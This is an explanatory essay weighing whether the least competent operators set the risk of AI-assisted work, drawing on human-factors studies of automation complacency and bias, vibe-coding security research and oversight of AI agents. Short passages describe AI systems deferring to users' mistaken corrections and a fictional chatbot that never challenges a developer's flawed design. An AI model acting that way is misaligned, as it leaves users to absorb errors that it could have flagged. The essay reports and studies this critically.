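# Human competence as the limiting factor in AI-assisted work: do the weakest operators set the risk?

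## The argument and its premises

The weakest-operator argument holds that when many people use the same powerful tool, the least competent of them, rather than the average or the best, determine how much harm it does. They miss the tool's mistakes, and the tool lets them produce a lot of work that contains those mistakes. An operator here is anyone who uses, supervises or approves the work of an automated tool, such as a pilot watching an autopilot or a person typing a question into a chatbot. The argument concerns honest error and excludes people who set out to do damage with AI, since greater competence would make them more dangerous. Most of the evidence comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and more recently from studies of AI users.

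A medical case illustrates the argument. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet, which meant giving up table salt (sodium chloride). After reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, they also got an answer that included bromide. It came with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning, yet the doctors could see what was wrong with it.

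The comparison is imperfect. The doctors had no access to the man's chat log, so nobody knows exactly what he read. They also already had a poisoned patient when they asked, which made bromide an easy mistake to spot. And the man was not a complete novice, since he had studied nutrition in college, which the doctors say inspired the experiment. Still, much the same output was harmless when the doctors used it and dangerous when he did. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism' syndrome*, an OpenAI spokesperson answered a reporter's question about the case by pointing to the terms of use, under which people should not rely on the output as a sole source, and this leaves the operator to catch the error.

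Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The tool lets people do work that they could not do unaided.
2. Less competent people catch fewer of the tool's errors.
3. The tool multiplies output, so uncaught errors multiply too.
4. Good work by strong users does not cancel the harm from bad work.

Therefore the weakest users set the risk.

"Slopworld 2035: The dangers of mediocre AI", an essay that the blogger titotal posted in April 2025, imagines a catastrophe caused by people trusting mediocre AI, whereas most stories of AI catastrophe involve machines much cleverer than people. A corporation buys an architecture firm, fires 99% of the architects and offers customers a chatbot. A property developer uses it to design an apartment block himself. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, there is no boiler room, and wheelchair users can't get in. An architect would have objected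 to all of this, but the developer doesn't recognise the problems and the chatbot never challenges his plans. He makes a bigger profit than usual because the design was so cheap, and the tenants live with the mould. Similar failures spread to other industries, and the story ends with a faulty AI warning system setting off a nuclear war.

titotal thinks this outcome very unlikely and says so. It is also only partly a story about weak operators. The developer is out of his depth, but the corporation got rid of the people who would have caught his mistakes, and in the story the government has waived most of the building rules.

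### How the premises look against the evidence

Premise 1 is the easiest to grant. Vibe coding is the obvious example. People describe the software they want in ordinary language and judge the result mostly by running it. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) asked 162 vibe coders (54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals) whether the practice let them build software they could not have built otherwise. On a five-point scale of agreement, the median answer was 5 among non-developers, 4 among novices and 3 among professionals. Nearly half of the non-developers never code any other way.

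Whether errors multiply along with output depends on whether anyone removes them. An earlier study found security vulnerabilities in about 40% of the completions that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, produced for prompts built around known weaknesses. But *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that developers may find and fix such flaws in review, so the figure doesn't show how insecure the finished software is. The paper therefore examined 200 vibe-coded applications already open to the public and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, or about six per application, so many flaws went uncaught. The count doesn't distinguish flaws the builders were unable to see from flaws they never looked for, however, and the argument needs a good share of them to be the first kind.

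A further difficulty with premise 3 is that the tool multiplies everybody's output. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, 68.5% of professionals used vibe coding for work, against 27.8% of non-developers, and professionals were twice as likely to use it for production software (33.3% against 16.7%). Non-developers leaned towards hobby projects, where a bug usually does little harm. The total risk depends on the volume and stakes of the work as well as error rates, so the conclusion follows only if weak operators do enough work that matters, as well as doing it badly.

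Premise 4 seems right for harm to a particular person. The man with bromide in his blood is not helped by other people getting sound dietary advice from ChatGPT, however many there are. But skilled people can also repair damage. In this case, doctors worked out what had happened and treated him, and he was stable two weeks after leaving hospital. The premise is stronger where the harm is irreversible or nobody competent sees it in time.

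### What it takes to catch an error

Premise 2 needs a measure, the catch rate, which is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that the operator notices and corrects. If a tool makes ten mistakes and the operator fixes four, the catch rate is 40% and six remain.

Even experts can miss many of an AI system's errors. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, planted errors among the system's outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Both rates matter because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless. The 44% measures only whether experts noticed the errors. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the instances where the AI was wrong and 17% of those where it was right, so disagreeing with the system had little to do with whether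 they changed anything.

Competence is harder to define than the catch rate. It covers skill at the task, knowledge of the tool's limits, and accurate judgement of one's own ability, and a person can have one of these without the others.

Many people now know, at least in general terms, that AI tools have limits. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* and found high awareness that generative AI makes mistakes. Many respondents said that they check its output, for instance against other online sources. Among the vibe coders, non-developers, novices and professionals gave similar ratings of how fragile and error-prone AI-written code is, but they differed in their ability to deal with those problems. Asked whether they give up on debugging because they can't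 understand the code, non-developers gave a median answer of 4 out of 5 and professionals 2. Most of these people already knew that AI can be wrong, so a warning label saying so would not have helped them.

The weakest operators may not be the worst judges of their own ability when they work with AI. In Kruger and Dunning's classic 1999 study, recounted in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), students in the bottom quarter on a test placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile. If that carried over to AI, the people least able to catch errors would also be the least likely to ask for help. But *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found that people working with ChatGPT performed better but were overconfident by about the same amount whatever their level of performance. Its two experiments gave some 500 participants,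 half of them using AI, reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. Participants were overconfident even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate self-assessment, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The most experienced AI users overestimated themselves the most, as Live Science reported in *The more that people use AI, the more likely they are to overestimate their own abilities*.

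*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a case study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, reports that experts more often recognised and ignored the assistant's fabrications, while non-experts often did not. Premise 2 predicts this pattern, but the finding is a qualitative observation from one setting. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) suggests a mechanism that would widen the gap, though its argument is conceptual and not based on measurement. AI systems tend to defer to the user, so they accept an expert's corrections, which improve the answer, but also a novice's mistaken ones, which make it worse.

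In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. They counted a failure as invisible if the conversation seemed to end well but had not given the user what they wanted. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. I would be wary of treating this as strong support for premise 2, for three reasons.

 

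Fluent users' conversations failed far more often (64% against 24%), partly because these users attempted harder tasks. Multiplying the failure rate by the share of failures that were invisible gives an invisible failure in about 21% of the least fluent users' conversations and 14% of the most fluent users', a much smaller gap. The measure is also somewhat circular, because pushing back on the AI both raises a user's fluency rating and makes failures visible. Finally, Potts and Sudhof measured skill with AI, not skill at the task.

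Even a clear gap in catch rates would not show whether operators looked at the output but couldn't see the mistakes (incompetence) or could have seen them but didn't look (carelessness). The two may follow different patterns. In the vibe-coding survey, confusion was worse among non-developers, but all three groups gave the same low median answer (2 out of 5) when asked about skipping checks. These answers are self-reported, and people may not admit to skipping checks. Failing to check is also not always careless. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces some over-reliance to operators who don't realise that they could do the job manually, or who misjudge how useful the tool is.

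### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea that automation demands more of its operators goes back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial control rooms. Bainbridge observed that designers tended to regard the operator as unreliable and to automate as much of the job as they could. The operator kept the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice meant watching the system and taking over when it failed.

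Taking over from an automated system is hard because something has usually gone wrong already, so the situation calls for unusual actions, and the operator is out of practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only been watching for long enough may have become an inexperienced one. The operator therefore "needs to be more rather than less skilled" than average. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

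So far this favours the weakest-operator argument, but Bainbridge's points about monitoring support it less. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer has the job because human judgement wasn't good enough, then checking its decisions is an impossible task for a human, however skilled. Bainbridge also noted that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that variability in human performance, which engineers tend to treat as a liability, is an asset, and that few of their usual solutions would work without it.

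Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined the terms the field still uses. "Use" means voluntarily turning automation on or off. "Misuse" means over-relying on a tool by accepting its output more often than its accuracy warrants. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat misuse as inadvertent and give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. "Disuse" means neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will then perform, leaving the operator with a role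 that is a by-product of the automation.

The weakest-operator argument is about misuse, which Parasuraman and Riley define as overreliance on automation. They hold that abuse, or automating work without due regard for the effect on human performance, can promote misuse. If so, some operators who seem weak are people in badly designed jobs. The fictional corporation in "Slopworld 2035" is a fair example of such abuse.

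Human-factors research is most relevant to premise 2, which it complicates more than it supports. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed studies of automation complacency (monitoring a system too little, so that its failures go unnoticed) and automation bias (relying on its output instead of checking other evidence). Both occurred in naive and expert participants. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Complacency arose when other tasks competed for the operator's attention, which has as much to do with workload as with ability.

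Skill still matters, because someone who doesn't know that bromide is toxic won't catch the error however closely they read. Skill therefore plausibly sets an upper limit on the share of errors an operator catches. How close an operator comes to that limit depends on whether they check, and more than half of the professional developers in the vibe-coding survey did not always check the code before using it.

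## Automation complacency: why people stop checking

Many of the professional developers who skip checking AI-written code could find at least some of its mistakes if they looked. Human-factors researchers call this kind of lapse automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* says it occurs when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than some standard requires and, as a result, misses a failure or notices it late. The standard is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because someone has to decide how often the person should check.

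An older definition, which NASA used to sort aviation incident reports, described complacency as self-satisfaction that makes people less vigilant because they wrongly assume that all is well. The newer definition does not require self-satisfaction.

People are more likely to become complacent about an automated task when they have other tasks to do. Manual tasks go wrong immediately if neglected, whereas the automated one mostly runs without attention, so people shift their effort to the manual tasks when the workload is heavy.

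*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment in which people did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulator. When a computer took over one task, they generally did better at the others, though the gain wasn't always statistically significant. They also had to note small slips in the computer's work and report them afterwards. They reported only 50% of the slips in steering, 40% of those in watching gauges and 25% of those in managing fuel, the most complex task. Each percentage comes from a group of six people, so it is rough.

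### Four gauges and a green light

The classic experiments on complacency used the same simulator. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments. The 1992 report describes the first experiment, with 24 adults, in detail. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, both by hand. A computer did most of the third task, which was watching four gauges.

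Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, one of the pointers drifted from its normal position. Usually the computer detected this, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared by itself.

For some participants, the computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (88%). For others, it always caught 9 (56%, although the 2010 review gives 52%). For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Everyone was told to concentrate on the two manual tasks but also to supervise the computer, since it was not completely reliable.

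People detected 33% of the computer's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability varied. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the final session, and the constant-reliability group improved but still didn't catch up. In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. Detection was then nearly perfect, and varying the computer's reliability made no difference.

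This result counts against the weakest-operator argument. Noticing that a pointer has moved takes little skill, and both groups had done it about equally well by hand during training. Yet one group caught failures at two and a half times the other's rate because the tool behaved differently for each group. A competence test given beforehand would not have predicted who would miss most of the failures.

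Participants monitored the computer worse when its reliability stayed the same. Those whose computer missed 7 malfunctions in every block did about as badly as those whose computer missed 2, which surprised the researchers and doesn't fit the simple explanation that people check a tool less because it is good. The researchers explained the result with psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a fixed view of a device on first meeting it and every similar encounter confirms that view. If the device keeps changing, the view has less chance to settle.

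The people who watched the gauges well were no worse at steering and fuel management than the constant-reliability group. If neglecting the gauges had freed useful effort for these manual tasks, the constant-reliability group should have done better at them, although 24 people may be too few to reveal a small difference. The single-task result shows that load matters, but the constant-reliability group apparently had spare attention that they didn't use.

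### Rarer failures, more practice

The automation in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment failed several times in ten minutes, which makes it a poor stand-in for an autopilot. They expected complacency to be just as real a problem with automation that was 99% reliable or better, but they didn't test this. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions by giving people a single failure to find in a session. Fewer people caught it when they had other tasks to do, and with those tasks they did worse if it came late in the session than if it came early.

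According to the 2010 review, even 60 minutes of practice did not help, which makes sense if the participants' trouble was never that they couldn't do the task. (Letting people meet the tool's failures during training works better.)

Averages also hide wide differences between people. In one block, up to half of one group detected no failures. This may be less serious than it sounds, because a block with the more reliable computer contained only two failures, so a person could score zero by missing both. Still, some people may be more prone to complacency than others, and Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to measure this "complacency potential" from people's attitudes to automation.

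If such a trait is stable, a modified form of the weakest-operator argument could still hold. Much of the harm would come from a few operators who stop checking, and an employer wouldn't find them by ranking staff by skill.

### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray, a human-factors researcher, objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. If a system rarely fails and people have other things to watch, the best strategy is to check it only occasionally, and even someone who follows that strategy will miss some failures. Complacency means checking less than the best strategy requires, so to show it, a researcher has to work out that strategy and then record where people look.

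Bagheri and Jamieson did both. They repeated the gauge experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker, and in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* they calculated the ideal way to divide attention between the tasks. They assumed that a person can look at one task at a time, for about a second, and that the three tasks matter equally. They then measured how performance on each task falls as people look at it less often, and searched for the division with the smallest total loss of performance.

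Ideally, an operator would have looked at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. These intervals were practically the same whether the computer was 88% or 56% reliable. Failures came without warning and lasted ten seconds, so the operator had to look as often to catch two of them as to catch seven.

By this standard, people with the constant 88% computer looked at the gauges too little, while those with a varying computer came close to the ideal. The constant 88% group also detected the fewest failures. The constant 56% group detected more, so the level of reliability made a difference in this replication, unlike in the original experiment.

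This doesn't quite answer Moray, because the conclusion is partly built into the model. The model measures harm by the percentage of failures missed, so missing two out of two is as bad as missing seven out of seven. Someone who cares about the number of failures has less reason to watch the more reliable computer, which was Moray's point. Bagheri and Jamieson note that people with a reliable system "look for nothing" more often. But they too found that the people who neglected the gauges did no better at steering or fuel management.

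The eye tracker also showed that by the eighth of the twelve blocks, people with the constant 88% computer were looking at the gauges about as efficiently as everyone else, which neither side had predicted. Complacency is supposed to grow with exposure to a reliable system, so Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency. Yet these people still detected fewer failures. They may have gone back to looking at the gauges without paying attention to them.

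*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives some support to that reading. The researchers trained 88 engineering students for about four hours to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and let them continue only if they passed a test without help. The students then got an automated aid that diagnosed the faults for them. The researchers warned them that it was not perfect and that they should always cross-check it. Cross-checking required clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which left a record of what the students had looked at.

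The researchers expected each correct diagnosis to raise trust in the aid and make checking seem like wasted effort. They also expected people to skip more checks when skipping one had no bad consequences. A visible failure would have the opposite effect, and a stronger one. Trust behaved roughly as expected, rising while the aid worked, falling sharply after one wrong diagnosis, and never fully recovering.

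Checking changed less. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen it fail at the start opened 97.4% of the information needed to verify its later correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not seen it fail. Neither figure fell significantly over time. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted the diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. But students were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones in a row than after five, which gives little support to the idea that complacency builds up steadily.

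Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the evidence. The other five had, but four of them seem to have clicked through it without taking it in. These numbers are tiny, but all 11 students had passed the skills test, and an employer who only counted clicks would have recorded five of them as diligent.

The gauge experiment also made it hard for participants to learn from their mistakes. A fault they missed went away after ten seconds, and nobody told them about it, so missing a fault looked the same to them as having no fault to find. The "invisible failures" in Potts and Sudhof's chatbot conversations are similar, since a user who leaves satisfied has no reason to check more carefully next time.

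### When a better tool is no safer

If a tool's error rate is e and the operator catches a share c of the errors, the share of outputs that stay wrong is e × (1 − c).

Suppose a tool makes mistakes in 5% of its outputs and an attentive operator catches 90% of them, so 50 mistakes in every 10,000 outputs go uncaught. A better tool with an error rate of 1% then replaces it, but the operator relaxes and catches only 40% of the mistakes. Now 60 in every 10,000 outputs contain uncaught mistakes, slightly more than before, even though the new tool makes one-fifth as many.

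In this example, the operator missed 10% of the errors with the old tool. The better tool makes a fifth as many errors, so the operator would have to miss 50% of them for the number of uncaught errors to return to its old level. If people also use the better tool for more work, that number rises further.

The same calculation applies to the gauge experiment, where e is the share of malfunctions the computer missed. The last two rows use the published detection rates and assume that the 33% average holds for the more reliable of the two constant computers.

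| Tool | Error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | Wrong and uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, old tool | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Invented example, better tool | 1% | 40% | 0.6% |
| Gauge computer, constant 88% reliability | 12.5% | 33% | 8.4% |
| Gauge computer, varying reliability | 28.1% | 82% | 5.1% |

So a computer that missed more than twice as many malfunctions left fewer of them unhandled, because the people watching it stayed alert. This result depends on the computer being unpredictable, not just less reliable. A computer with a constant 56% reliability would have left about 29% of malfunctions unhandled.

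Improving reliability is still worthwhile. In the example above, cutting the error rate by a factor of a hundred would outweigh complacency, since the final error rate would be only 0.05% even if the operator caught nothing. The evidence that people check less as reliability rises is also mixed. Bagheri and Jamieson found that the level of reliability had an effect, but the original experiment found none. The danger is greatest when people treat modest improvements as large ones.

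For the weakest-operator argument, the calculation means that the catch rate depends on both the operator and the tool. An expert who would recognise 90% of the errors but examines only a third of the outputs catches 30% of the errors, while a novice who would recognise 40% and examines every output catches 40%.

### Does the word blame the operator?

Sidney Dekker, who writes on accidents and human error, regards "complacency" as a folk label that seems to explain an accident but doesn't. The diving-safety site The Human Diver quotes his *Field Guide*, in which he calls it "a huge term" that covers inattention, laziness, rule-breaking and more. The label also invites circular reasoning, where someone says a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, then cites the missed warning as evidence of their complacency.

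Accident investigators use the word "complacency" freely. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 and classed 75% of them under "complacency and over familiarity". A category that broad may reflect the investigators' habits as much as the workers'. In one case near Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back along a line still open to trains, as they had done earlier that day without incident. They all agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part.

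The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones would replace the word "complacency" with two questions: did people see the risk, and if so, did they decide to accept it? These questions are more useful in practice, because a warning may help people who haven't seen the risk but won't help those who have.

Moray shared the worry about blame. In 2000, he and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out that calling behaviour complacent makes the operator responsible when the fault may lie in poor system design. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) adds evidence from breast screening, using a tool that marks suspicious areas on X-ray images for expert readers. The tool led some readers to make more errors on some cases, even though readers reported that they mistrusted it. If those reports were accurate, contentment with the tool can't fully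 explain the errors.

Alberdi and colleagues describe another way the same errors can arise. Making an alerting tool more sensitive usually also produces more false alarms. Dealing with these takes time and mental effort, so people search the rest of the image less thoroughly. They may then miss something even though they never relied on the tool, so telling them to trust it less would not help.

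Parasuraman replied that complacency can be defined by what people do and measured. A researcher records how often someone checks, compares this with a standard and looks at what the person missed. This resolves the circularity if the researcher measures checking separately from misses. The 1993 experiment inferred complacency from missed failures alone, so the eye-tracking study was needed to measure checking itself.

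The reply also weakens the link between complacency and blame. Both groups in the gauge experiment had the same instructions and the same manual ability, and the researchers produced complacency in one group by changing the software. If a supervisor had reprimanded the people who caught 33%, the next people at those desks would probably have done no better. Earl Wiener, who asked in 1981 whether the term was any use for air safety, blamed complacency on "experience, training and knowledge", which should prevent accidents. If he was even partly right, the most complacent operators may not be the weakest.

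### Watching AI agents

People who use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, have a job much like the one in the gauge experiment, but harder. They wait while the system works and step in if something goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what users must do to approve an agent's actions properly: judge each decision as an expert in the task would, follow a plan with many steps, remember what the agent has already done and foresee side effects, all while trying to get their own work done. Current interfaces are not designed to support this.

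The gauge watchers also knew exactly what a failure looked like, whereas someone using an agent may have to work out what counts as an error as well as where it is. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, treats defining and locating errors as a separate problem, because people can't correct errors they haven't found.

*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) suggests that people often miss defects even when they make an effort to check. In the study, 36 people oversaw AI agents on tasks that included silent defects, which cause no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a good deal.

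This is hard to call complacency by the three marks, since people were checking but checked the wrong things. Competence also matters again here, because anyone can see a pointer move, but choosing a test that would reveal a hidden fault requires some idea of what the fault might be. The weakest-operator argument may therefore apply better to AI agents than to gauges, though a study of 36 people can't show how much of the difference between them came from skill.

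*Looks Fine to Me* doesn't recommend constant vigilance, because reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) argues that perfect vigilance is impossible for humans anyway. Users need help recognising when the evidence in front of them can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. People who feel equally sure about every task can't tell which one deserves a second look. Visible failures sometimes made participants look more closely, as they did for the engineering students, but the effect did not always last.

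## Automation bias: why people follow wrong advice

If a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on a computer's advice while the cockpit instruments contradict it, researchers attribute the error to automation bias, a term closely associated with the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Complacency explains a different kind of error, in which someone misses a pointer they were supposed to be watching.

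Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), use the term for errors people make when they use a computer's prompts as a shortcut instead of carefully seeking and processing information themselves. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the tool gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows the tool's wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite other evidence.

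### What counts as automation bias

Omission errors overlap heavily with complacency, since both involve a failure that the tool didn't flag. Commission errors differ because they involve a wrong alert or recommendation from the tool.

Workload also seems to matter less for automation bias. In the gauge experiment, people caught nearly every failure when watching the gauges was their only job. But *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer on medical images or interpreting heart traces.

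Automation bias also resembles anchoring, in which an initial suggestion pulls a person's judgement towards it, whoever made the suggestion. Giving people advice under different labels can help distinguish the two, as Klingbeil and colleagues did in a 2024 experiment described by Jovchevski and colleagues. Participants first judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate. They then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or an expert. Among participants who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received AI-labelled advice to cooperate. Expert-labelled advice had no significant effect. If anchoring alone explained the results, both labels should have had about the same effect.

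For an error to count as automation bias, the person must also have had access to evidence against the tool. Jovchevski and colleagues interpret "access" fairly strictly: a person with the expertise their role requires could recognise the evidence as contradictory if they made the effort. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when no instrument contradicts it isn't biased, and neither is someone whose workload makes checking unreasonable.

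This condition matters for the weakest-operator argument because many errors by the least competent users may be plain ignorance, which automation bias doesn't cover. A doctor who prescribed bromide as a salt substitute on ChatGPT's advice would clearly be showing automation bias. It is less clear that the man who poisoned himself was, because he may not have known enough to see that anything was wrong. The experiments on automation bias mostly concern people who had the means to know better.

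### Pilots who knew the procedure

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied how crews in a flight simulator handled an engine shutdown with either a paper or an electronic checklist. The most automated electronic version sensed the aircraft's state and marked items complete without asking the pilots. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a paper checklist.

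These percentages probably rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a simulation with twelve crews and three checklists, two electronic and one paper. If the figures come from the same flights, and each checklist went to a third of the crews, the result is a comparison of three crews out of four with one out of four.

In the 1992 study, Mosier and colleagues also compared working from a checklist with working from memory. They concluded that carrying out the steps from memory discourages crews from gathering information too. A pilot reciting a memorised procedure isn't trusting a computer, so part of the problem may be that any quick routine makes looking for more information seem unnecessary.

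The 1998 study tested professional pilots in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The pilots made omission errors at about 55% of the opportunities. The experimenters also set off a false engine fire warning. They had reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

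The same pilots later said in a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Two-thirds also remembered seeing supporting evidence that had not been there.

These pilots knew the right answer but did something else. If two-thirds of trained pilots can misremember what they saw a short time earlier, surveys of how often people check AI output may greatly overstate the rate.

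But the fire warning was a single event, and pilots might also have reacted to a false alarm from an old-fashioned fire bell. Researchers need to give people the same events with and without automation to find out how much it contributes.

### What the aid cost and what it gained

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in an experiment they published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever something on either needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended an action. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong.

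The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, did not flag six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although an infallible instrument on the same screen contradicted each one. About a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

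Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Aviation Today's article omits this result and says the findings should set off alarm bells about cockpit design.

Judging by the averages, the aid gained each student about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost them about six on the other 12. This may understate the aid's net benefit, because Skitka counted any response to the six unannounced events as noticing them, even a wrong one, whereas the 88 ordinary events required a correct response. That may partly explain why students without the aid missed only 3% of the unannounced events but failed on 18% of the ordinary ones.

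Students with the aid were no better at steering, and they found the work just as hard.

### Saving effort, deferring to the machine and sharing responsibility

Researchers have proposed three main causes of automation bias. People may want to save effort; Aviation Today quotes Skitka as saying that they "like to take short cuts." They may also treat the computer as an authority, or feel that it shares responsibility for the job.

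The effort explanation predicts that people follow a wrong instruction because they haven't looked at the other evidence, while the authority explanation predicts that they look at it but give the computer's recommendation more weight. Skitka tried to separate the two by showing 200 students both sources in three written scenarios: a damaged aeroplane, a car with possible engine trouble and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. The students had to choose between a computer's recommendation and the gauge readings, and each question stated how reliable both sources were.

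On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01 for the aeroplane, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. When one source was more reliable, people generally preferred it. Because people showed no general tendency to discount the gauges, Skitka concluded that those in the simulator had mostly failed to look at them.

The scenarios were hypothetical, so the results may not hold for real operators, who rarely get two conflicting readings side by side with a reliability figure for each. The averages also hide differences between people. In the aeroplane scenario, one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

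They also found that people in the car and reactor scenarios tended to favour whichever source recommended doing something, which is neither laziness nor deference. When the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and the gauges didn't, the average choice was 0.36 in the computer's favour. When the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer didn't, it was 0.38 in favour of the gauges. The wrong instructions in the simulator were to act, usually when the gauges implied that people should do nothing, so a preference for action may explain some commission errors. It can't explain omission errors, because in those the person does nothing.

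As for authority, people can follow a machine without overestimating its reliability. The aid in the 1999 experiment announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right. The students who used it estimated both figures at about 82%, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Other findings fit the authority explanation better. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human one. Participants trusted the aid more when the researchers explained why it might make mistakes, even though they had been told that it made twice as many errors as they themselves did. The trust game also suggests that an AI label alone can influence people.

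Lack of effort and respect for the machine may both lead people to follow wrong advice, but at different stages. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's earlier work found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience when the contrary evidence was easy to see, but mattered much less than attention and effort when people had to look for the evidence. Effort may therefore largely determine whether people discover a conflict, while respect for the machine may largely determine how they respond to it.

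The evidence on shared responsibility is weaker. Among students with the aid, those who felt it reduced their responsibility made more commission errors, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.66. But they answered the question after the experiment, and someone who had followed the aid all along might well describe it that way.

Skitka also tested whether a second person would notice wrong instructions that the first missed. In an experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and the others worked in pairs, with one as pilot and the other as co-pilot. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the people working alone. They may have put in less effort because they shared the task, which psychologists call social loafing. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so they may simply have been busy.

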